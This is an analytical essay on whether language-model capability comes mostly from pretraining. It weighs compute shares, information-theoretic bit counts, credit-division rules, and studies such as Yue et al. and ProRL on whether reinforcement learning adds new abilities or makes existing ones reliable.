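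Epoch AI raises the resulting question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training text. Suppose a teacher used 10^26 FLOP and three students used 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 10^24. If we count only the students' own training, they may all beat models trained without a teacher that used several times as much compute. If we add the teacher's compute to each, all three students have totals of about 10^26, even if their scores differ widely. If we divide the teacher's compute among the students, each student's total depends on how many others there are.

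According to media reports that Epoch AI reviewed, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Laboratories use such experiments to find better training recipes, so reducing the compute needed for a final run may itself take a lot of compute. GPT-5's final run, for example, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development probably used more, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

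Counting all the compute a laboratory uses would put GPT-5 back in the order that the premise predicts, but it would also change the premise. Barak's argument depends on the compute of the training run, because Barak goes on to ask how much of that compute was pretraining. Compute used on thousands of discarded experiments is not part of any gradient step of the finished model.

### Adjusting compute to fit

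To make the claim hold for models from different years, people usually replace compute with effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. For example, if GPT-5's methods made each FLOP ten times as effective as in GPT-4.5, GPT-5 could have used fewer FLOP but more effective compute, and the more capable model would again be the one with more compute in this sense.

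Whether effective compute explains differences in capability depends on how we calculate the factor that adjusts for better methods. Suppose an older model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 55, while a newer one used 10^25 and scores 60. If older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to reach 60, we can assign the newer model 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, which puts it first on both measures. If it had scored 50, we would have given it a smaller factor, and it would have come second on both. When we calculate effective compute from the scores this way, capability rises with it by definition, so no pair of scores could show otherwise.

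The claim becomes testable if somebody fixes the factor beforehand. A developer could train small models with an old and a new recipe, find that the new one needs a quarter of the compute, and predict that a 10^24 FLOP run with the new recipe will match a 4 × 10^24 FLOP run with the old one. That prediction could easily be wrong, because the maths results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that some improvements help large models more than small ones. The factor also depends on what one measures. The constant learning rate that Yano and colleagues tested has a factor below 1 when judged by pretraining loss but above 1 when judged by scores after fine-tuning.

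## Whether a stage's share of the compute is its share of the capability

Effective compute is used to compare one model with another. Barak's conclusion is about the stages of a single model's training, so he needs two more premises: that nearly all training compute goes into pretraining, and that a stage's share of the compute is also its share of the intelligence. The first was true in 2023, but pretraining's share has since fallen, and for at least one model it appears to be less than half. The second is more seriously flawed, because it fails even within pretraining.

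### How much compute post-training takes

Barak's description of fine-tuning as the cherry on the cake echoes a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which predictive learning was the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training, applies the comparison to language models but adds that with agents, RL may take a larger share of the compute than the cherry implies.

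DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes unusually detailed figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of input the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training was about 0.2% of the total, close to Barak's estimate. A month later the company released R1, a reasoner built on V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned by RL alone, and for another 80 hours to train R1. Including the 5,000 GPU-hours used to prepare fine-tuning examples, the total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, which is 5.5% of what V3's pretraining took, or 1.7% without R1-Zero.

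*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining compute. If pretraining used about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, that budget is over 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times what V3's post-training used a year earlier. DeepSeek lists too little post-training compute as one reason open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks.

In its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor had scaled up RL 20 times from Composer 1 while keeping the same base. If RL made up most of the post-training, then Composer 1's RL had already used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. But Cursor did not disclose the amounts of compute or name the base model, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Exceeding pretraining compute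 would also be much easier with a small base model than with a leading laboratory's largest one.

| Model | Released | Post-training compute as a percentage of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Published GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.7%, or 5.5% with R1-Zero | Published GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 2025 | About 12% for the extended RL run alone | Published run times |
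| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% | Developer's statement |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% | Developer's statement |

Estimates of RL's share of training compute for the leading closed models are mostly guesses. A figure of 20% circulated online in July 2026, but it was a chatbot's estimate based on public models and hints about private ones. The true share could be much higher or lower.

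The percentages also depend on what one counts. In RL the model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about 6. Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the developer trains on every attempt, and 57% if the developer keeps one in four. Leaving it out would understate RL's share considerably. DeepSeek's GPU-hours cover whole runs, so they presumably include generation.

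GPU-hours and FLOP also give different shares, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train on it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of RL contains half as many FLOP as an hour of pretraining, so R1's 5.5% in GPU-hours would be about 2.8% in FLOP. Cursor did not specify which unit it used. If it used GPU time, pretraining might still account for most of the FLOP in Composer 1.5.

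Neither unit includes everything that went into a model. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by having it imitate models from the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours leave out the compute used to train those models. The figures also leave out experiments. Final training runs took a minority of research compute at OpenAI, and Epoch AI found the same at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. At these companies, the stage percentages therefore cover less than half of the research compute.

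Despite these uncertainties, the trend is clear enough to cast doubt on Barak's second premise. Pretraining still took about nine-tenths of the compute in the most heavily post-trained models with published figures, but post-training's share was a hundred times what Barak allowed. For a new closed model, we can no longer assume that pretraining took even a majority of the compute.

### Why a FLOP does not always do the same work

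Suppose a model's capability rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, from 0 at 10^20 FLOP to 50 at 10^25. The last 90% of the compute then adds only 10 points, a fifth of the gain. The first 0.1% takes the model to 10^22 FLOP and adds 20 points, or two-fifths. The other 99.9%, the share Barak assigned to the whole of pretraining, adds the remaining 30.

A defender of Barak might replace the proportional rule with this logarithmic one for all the stages together. Post-training would then get even less credit, because it comes last, when each additional FLOP adds the least to the score. Post-training that increased the compute by 10% would add 0.4 points. Even if it doubled the compute, it would add only 3 points, or 6% of the final score.

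Both rules assume that a FLOP adds the same amount of capability in every stage. Scaling laws for loss don't support that assumption, because researchers fitted them to runs in which the model only predicted text. They describe the effect of more pretraining, but not the effect of letting the model attempt maths problems and rewarding it for right answers.

The little evidence that compares the stages suggests that they can differ greatly in how much capability they add for the same compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration of how GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5, each dollar moved from the old kind of post-training to the new kind saved 90 dollars of pretraining. The ratio is unlikely to be the same on a test of geography.

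SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models came from post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed this, and the claim doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL compute and how much from better tasks and methods. But if the claim is even roughly right, pretraining compute's share of capability cannot have stayed near 99.9% on any test where those models improved substantially.

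How much capability a FLOP adds in one stage compared with another also changes over time. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably learned to get much more out of RL compute since o1 and o3. A FLOP of RL in 2026 may therefore add more capability than one did in 2024, so even an accurate measurement of a stage's contribution per FLOP would soon be out of date.

### Dividing the credit when both stages are needed

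RL can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. An untrained network that chooses at random among 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10^15 of getting a three-token answer right, so RL could run for a very long time without giving a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's success partly to the large amount of maths and code in V3's pretraining text. Because of that text, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could strengthen the good ones.

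A better base model can also make the later stage more productive. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. Some of what pretraining adds therefore does not show up until RL is complete.

Suppose a base model scores 10 on a maths test and RL raises its score to 60, while RL on an untrained network leaves the score at 0. There are several reasonable ways to divide the 60 points between pretraining and RL.

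| Counting rule | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Add the stages in the order developers run them | 10 | 50 |
| Add RL first, then pretraining | 60 | 0 |
| Average the two orders | 35 | 25 |
| Count how far the score falls without the stage | 60 | 50 |
| Divide by compute, with 5% of it in RL | 57 | 3 |

The first row gives RL most of the credit, and the second gives it none. The fourth row adds up to 110 because removing either stage destroys points that depended on both. All of these rules are consistent with the three scores. They differ in how they divide the 50 points that appear only when the model has had both kinds of training, and the scores don't determine how to divide those points.

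The average in the third row is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint project. It depends on how we divide training into stages. Suppose we count pretraining as two stages, say general web text and mid-training, and the model scores 0 if either is missing. Averaging over every order now gives 43 points to the two pretraining stages together and 17 to RL. RL's credit has fallen by a third, though the training and the scores are the same.

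Credit is even harder to divide when a model learns by imitating other models that were trained with RL. To make V3.2, DeepSeek first used large amounts of RL to train specialist models from a single base model in six fields, including maths, programming and agentic search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. Models trained to imitate those examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a further round of RL closed the gap. The final model therefore got most of these skills by imitation, but the specialists had needed RL to acquire them, and RL had worked because of the base model.

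An experiment can still show what happens when a developer changes one stage and keeps the others fixed, which is what a developer cares about when deciding what to do next. But if a model needed both stages, the result can't be converted into a percentage of the model's intelligence.

### Measuring the stages in bits

Another way to defend Barak's conclusion is to compare how much each stage teaches the model rather than how much compute it uses. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison of this kind in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

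Pretraining gives the model the correct next token at every position. Identifying one token out of 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The model gains only about 11 bits per token once it has learned which tokens are common, and fewer once it can use the preceding text. Ord puts the information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. This is close to the loss of 1.97 predicted for Chinchilla, which is 2.85 bits after converting from natural logarithms.

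RL with a pass-or-fail reward tells the model much less. At the end of an attempt it learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most 1 bit. If *p* is the probability of success, the average information in the result is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This reaches 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. DeepSeek-R1 could reason for up to 32,000 tokens, and its first version used about 12,000 on hard competition problems. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

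Agents work on longer tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on software and research tasks, it allowed the model about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. Ord guesses that about a million of these were output. If developers train on tasks of that length, the model gains less than 1 bit of information per million output tokens, about three million times less per token than in pretraining.

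Suppose a model processes 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and generates another 10 trillion in RL, in attempts of a million tokens each. Pretraining provides 30 trillion bits of information, or almost 4 terabytes. RL provides at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. By this measure, a developer could use half of all training compute for RL and still have almost all the information come from pretraining.

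The same arithmetic explains why pretraining has to come first. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 100,000, showing it that token provides about 17 bits. Letting it guess and telling it whether it was right provides only 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong. The difference shrinks as the model improves, and a developer gets the most information from RL on tasks that the model completes about half the time.

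### What the bit counts leave out

Ord presents his figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, and the limit for pretraining is probably far too high. In the refitted Chinchilla law, no predictor can eliminate 2.62 of the 2.85 bits, which leaves about 0.23 bits for patterns the model could still learn. Ord also checks his 3 bits against a guess at GPT-4's size, which implies about 3 bits of storage per training token, but storage capacity is also only an upper limit on what a model learns. Using 0.23 bits instead of 3 reduces pretraining's advantage on million-token tasks from three million to about 230,000, which is still enormous.

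The ceiling for RL is too low for some current methods. Ord notes that developers could give partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to provide much denser feedback. If an agent tries to use a tool that does not exist, recovers, and then makes hundreds of good tool calls, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, listing the tools that do exist, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for each token. It then trains the model to produce those better probabilities without the hint. The model gets feedback on many tokens at the place where it went wrong, in addition to the final reward.

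AlphaGo Zero had a similar advantage. It learned by playing against itself, but it learned more from each position than who won, because it also trained to match the move probabilities it had worked out through a long search. Its opponent was as strong as it was, so each side had about an even chance of winning and the result carried close to one full bit. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore applies to pass-or-fail rewards, and a developer can get around it by designing a richer signal.

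A small amount of information can also produce a large change in the model's parameters. When an attempt succeeds, RL typically raises the probability of every token in it. Success or failure is a single bit that sets the direction of the change, but the attempt's thousands of tokens affect how the parameters move. So the fact that RL supplies a millionth of the information doesn't mean it accounts for a millionth of the change in the network.

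The most important objection is that some bits are more useful than others. To someone opening a safe, its four-digit code is more useful than a novel, though the code contains only 13 bits and the novel contains hundreds of thousands. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use for any particular task, such as what was in a hastily written forum comment or which pastry a certain bakery is known for. The bit at the end of an RL attempt records whether the model did what the developer wanted. If a model already knows several ways to attack a problem, a few bits about which to try first could raise its score a great deal.

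This explains how RL can improve a model so quickly. Developers can sometimes take a model from rarely completing a task to nearly always completing it in a few hundred or a few thousand gradient steps. Pretraining has no comparable effect on a single task in so few steps. But the explanation also supports Barak's side, because a few well-aimed bits are enough only when the model already has so much knowledge, and they could not teach it English.

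Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts often works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a training signal at every token. This is weaker evidence for the importance of aim than it is sometimes taken to be. By a simple count of bits per token, fine-tuning should work far better, but a model learns almost nothing new about the world from text it wrote itself. The main new information is that the attempts succeeded, which RL also uses, and fine-tuning on successes alone discards what the model could have learned from its failures. A careful count of information would therefore not have predicted a large advantage for fine-tuning.

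Ord suspects that RL succeeds by making a model much better at the tasks it trains on, with little improvement on others. DeepMind's early RL agents could reach superhuman scores on an Atari game, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that surprised even OpenAI. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows. If he is right, RL will account for a large share of a model's capability on tests of the skills developers trained for, but a small share across the full range of subjects people write about.

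The information argument is convincing about where a model's breadth of knowledge comes from, but its step from information to capability is weak. Even if a GPU-hour of RL can convey less information to the model than a GPU-hour of pretraining, it does not follow that the hour of RL improves the model by correspondingly less.

### Bits of selection

Another way to count bits is based on what the model can do. Each stage's contribution is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raises the probability of success on a task, so each doubling counts as one bit of selection.

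Take a problem whose only correct answer is 20 tokens long. A network that picks at random among 100,000 tokens will produce it with probability 10^−100. Suppose that pretraining raises this to 0.1% and RL then raises it to 90%. Pretraining has multiplied the probability by 10^97, and RL by 900, so the bits of selection are

pretraining: log₂(10^97) = 322.2

RL: log₂(900) = 9.8

By this count, 97% of the capability comes from pretraining. Raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten matters enormously to users, but it is a small step compared with getting from random tokens to an occasional right answer.

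One could reply that RL sometimes helps with tasks on which the base model seemed to have no chance. (Whether it adds abilities there or makes existing ones reliable is a separate dispute.) Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each as hard for a random network as the problem above, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 10^−20, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL then accounts for 65 bits. But the random network's chance of completing all 20 steps was 10^−2000, so pretraining accounts for about 6,580 bits, and RL's share falls to 1%. A longer task raises the bits for both stages and leaves pretraining far ahead.

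That robustness comes mostly from using random tokens as the starting point, because almost any training improves on them. Suppose a tiny model has learned spelling, grammar and a little about the subject, which raises its chance of producing the 20-token answer from 10^−100 to 10^−30. That improvement accounts for 233 of the 332 bits, or 70%. If bits of selection measured capability, the tiny model would have 70% of the finished model's capability, even though it could make a billion attempts every second for the age of the universe and probably never get the answer right.

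The count also changes with the form of the answer. If the correct answer is 40 tokens long and the two trained models have the same success rates as before, pretraining is credited with 654 bits and RL still with 9.8, so RL's share of the credit halves because the answer is longer.

The measure shows how narrow the search is by the time RL begins. A model with a success rate of 0.1% needs about ten bits of selection to reach 90%, and RL could supply that much information even at a fraction of a bit per attempt. In the earlier example, 10 million attempts could in principle supply enough for up to a million unrelated improvements of this size. So pretraining can supply nearly all the bits of selection, while RL turns a model that hardly ever succeeds into one that usually does. The claim that capability comes "mostly" from pretraining is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether "mostly"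 refers to the bits of selection or to the gain in success rate.

### What the laboratories' spending reveals

It would be odd for laboratories to use so much compute on RL if it taught models so little per GPU-hour. A developer with a fixed budget should move compute between stages until the last GPU-hour in each brings the same improvement. By this reasoning, a laboratory that gives 20% of its compute to RL must find the last GPU-hour of RL about as valuable as the last GPU-hour of pretraining.

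That is a good argument against the view that RL is nearly worthless per GPU-hour. But it is about the last hour in each stage, and the total contribution of a stage depends on all the earlier hours too. Suppose that capability is

4 log₁₀ *P* + log₁₀ *R*

where *P* is pretraining compute and *R* is RL compute. The best split is 80% pretraining and 20% RL, because the last FLOP in each stage then brings the same gain. Let the total be 10^26 FLOP, so that *P* is 8 × 10^25 and *R* is 2 × 10^25. If both stages begin to help at 10^20 FLOP, RL has brought 18% of the total gain. If RL begins to help only at 10^23, it has brought 9%. The best split is the same in both cases.

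The developer's best choice is also the same if capability is proportional to *P*^0.4 × *R*^0.1, because taking logarithms turns this into a sum whose weights have the same ratio of 4 to 1. But in a product, removing either stage leaves no capability, so there is no natural way to divide the credit. A laboratory's budget could therefore be exactly right and still not show how much of the model's capability came from RL.

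Developers also divide up compute for reasons other than the returns to it. Good text is running short, while developers can keep generating attempts at a problem as long as they have a way to check the answers. Writing a program that checks the answer to a maths problem takes much less human work than writing out the solution. Some skills, such as recovering from a failed command halfway through a long job, rarely appear in text people have written. A developer might put a large share of compute into RL because there is no other good way to get those skills, even if RL uses compute inefficiently.

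Developers use alternatives to RL where they exist. Distilling from a model that already reasons well takes far less compute than learning the same skill by trial and error, but a laboratory trying to surpass every existing model has no such teacher and has to use RL. A distilled model's compute split will be closer to Barak's 99.9%, as DeepSeek-V3's was, even when its skills came from another model's RL.

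## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

RL's growing share of compute matters less for Barak's conclusion if RL only makes a model reliable at things it could already do. The abilities would still come from the predictor, even if developers needed a lot of compute to bring them out. If RL can also give a model abilities that its base model lacked, the conclusion gets weaker as RL runs get larger. Researchers have argued over this since early 2025, partly because "could already do" can mean several things.

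### A test for what is already in the base model

Taken literally, the phrase "already in the base model" applies to every finite text. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. In this sense, the proof of an unsolved conjecture, if there is one, is already in the base model, and in an untrained network too.

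*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes a testable criterion, under which a solution counts as available if the model produces it often enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. Whether a solution meets this criterion depends on the number of samples and the sampling settings, so a claim that it is available means little unless it states both.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

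pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will solve it at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Experimenters don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

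A model's pass@k on a test is an average over the problems, so the problems it can never solve limit its score. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the rest. The model's pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 43%, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%, however large *k* is. At large *k*, pass@k therefore measures the share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage. A run of failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, because even after 1,024 failures in a row, a success rate of up to about 0.3% is consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level.

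### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For maths, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The RL-trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in maths with images, though RL had started from instruction-tuned models in those tests.

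In a separate experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and followed it as training went on.

| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

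RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy on new problems while slightly reducing the number it could solve at all. That can happen if RL makes the model stick to one approach. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, and after RL it solves eight of them on 60% of attempts and never solves the other two. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

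Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this method. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would hit the right answer to about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had reached the right answer to seven of these. One case was unclear, and the model had at least one sound solution to five of the other six. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

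Imitation widened coverage, whereas RL narrowed it. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every *k*. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on one maths dataset, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the RL-trained version scored 41% and the fine-tuned version 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version scored 67%, the base model 63% and the RL-trained version 55%. These results fit Barak's view, because imitation uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. But the text that widened the distilled model's coverage came from R1, which had learned to reason through RL.

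### ProRL and the problems it gained

A month after Yue and colleagues published, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia. They claimed that long enough RL on unfamiliar kinds of tasks can find problem-solving methods that the base model lacks entirely. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group. To keep the model exploring, they periodically reset the reference version that training keeps it close to, among other changes to the method.

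*ProRL* started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1, not from a base model in the strict sense. So it tests whether RL can go beyond a model that has copied another model's reasoning, which is a somewhat different question from whether RL can go beyond pretraining.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, tested the released models with far more samples. They drew up to 8,192 answers per maths problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which of about 3,400 questions each model solved at least once. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Every other RL-trained model they examined, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than it gained, though the numbers were small for the largest ones.

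Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside maths, which fits the claim that RL helps most on unfamiliar tasks. ProRL also kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a box-moving game, and colouring graphs of 20 points. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt and the other model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

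Chance alone doesn't explain the losses. A question that both models solve about once in 8,192 attempts may count as a gain or a loss, but luck would produce roughly equal numbers of each. Guessing could explain some of the losses, especially on AIME, where the starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems with 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Purely random guesses would find nearly every answer in that many attempts. RL had made the model's final answers much less varied, so the model would also have made fewer lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only the final answer can distort results at such large *k*.

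After RL, the model could solve a few dozen questions that thousands of samples from the starting model had missed, so the strict claim that RL adds nothing is false for this model. But these gains were small compared with the improvement in reliability, and they came with losses.

### Whether a reliable chain of steps is a new ability

Even the problems that *ProRL* gained may not have required anything new. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, gives an objection based on the 20-step task used earlier to illustrate bits of selection. If RL raises the success rate per step from 10% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task goes from one in 10^20 to 36%. An experimenter would see pass@k go from zero at any affordable *k* to a respectable score. Byrnes does not think that going from 10% to 95% on steps the model could already do deserves to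 be called a new solution pathway. (He says that he only skimmed the *ProRL* paper and may have misunderstood its case.)

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* used the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. A base model with a 50% chance of success at each of 20 steps would complete all of them about once in a million attempts. If RL makes the whole chain reliable, the participant argued, it has enabled an ability that nobody could have got from the base model in practice. The participant therefore discounted Yue and colleagues' result altogether.

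They agree about what RL does but disagree about what to count as a new ability. If capability means what a model can do on tasks, a model that completes the chain 36% of the time has a capability that the starting model lacked. Someone deciding whether to let it run a power station would use this definition. If we want to know where the model's understanding came from, Byrnes's view is stronger, because pretraining had already taught the model every step.

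To check whether this explanation is right in a particular case, Qu suggests giving the base model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish. In Byrnes's example, a model given the first 19 steps should complete the last one on 10% of attempts. If a checker could confirm each step, the model would need about 200 tries at single steps to reach the whole solution, instead of 10^20 tries at the whole. If a base model still got stuck at step 12 after thousands of attempts, it would lack something that RL had to supply. Whole-solution pass@k can't distinguish these two cases because it is zero in both.

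One reader told Byrnes that mathematical discoveries tend to combine known concepts around a small new insight, so one can't infer the size of an advance from how much of it is new. Byrnes replied that this describes small advances. Over 200 years, number theorists developed concepts that take a student years to learn, and he sees no sign that RL on language models is producing anything comparable. As evidence, he notes that people can still mostly read models' chains of thought. This is suggestive at best, since a model could use unfamiliar concepts internally and still write in ordinary language.

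### Experiments with known pretraining data

Nobody knows exactly what was in a real language model's pretraining text, so it's hard to tell whether a skill that appears after RL is new or was already present but rare. Several groups have avoided this problem by building small artificial settings in which they control all the training data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems from four ranges of difficulty and tested them with up to 128 attempts per problem. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

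On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the training problems. On longer problems, RL also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve some of those training problems given many attempts. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed, did not bring the same gains. So RL expanded what the model could do only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of its range.

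The model also needed some prior exposure to the subject. In another experiment, most of the pretraining problems had one kind of setting, such as animals in a zoo, and a small share had another, such as teachers in a school. The problems in the rarer setting had only two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to extend the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, RL could train the model to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations, even though pretraining had supplied little more than the vocabulary and the simplest steps.

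These results suggest an explanation for the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested RL mostly on school and competition maths, which is common in pretraining data, and found that it made models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. *ProRL* included puzzles that are rare in ordinary text, and its gains were mainly on those puzzles. The explanation would be stronger with evidence that the puzzles were at the edge of the starting model's competence.

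*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows what the new solutions consist of. The researchers invented a grammar in which a letter can expand into a string of letters and that string can contract back into the letter. They pretrained a model on single expansions and contractions, then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to one letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. No step-by-step solution to the hard problems fitted into the 256 tokens the model could write, so it had to find a shortcut.

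On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, then *bae* contracts to *a* in two steps. The model began to write this as a single move, although no such move had appeared in pretraining, and it later reused these combined moves on other problems. They began to spread after about 5,000 training steps, so a shorter run would not have shown them.

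Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first and then stalled, because it had picked up many invalid shortcuts. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and three failures. GRPO compares the successes with the failures and makes the rewrite less likely. Imitation uses only the successes, so the model learns to copy the rewrite.

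This is a good example of RL adding an ability that the base model lacked in practice, though largely because of the limit on length. With more room to write, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems by ordinary steps. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also apply its new shortcuts to a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

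### Knowing the parts is not enough

Qu tested whether RL teaches a model to combine steps it can already do, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 48213 becomes 82134, and the other adds three to the first digit, so that 48213 becomes 78213. Each test problem required two to four operations in a given order and included both kinds. The results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended heavily on what it had practised before RL.

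| Training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

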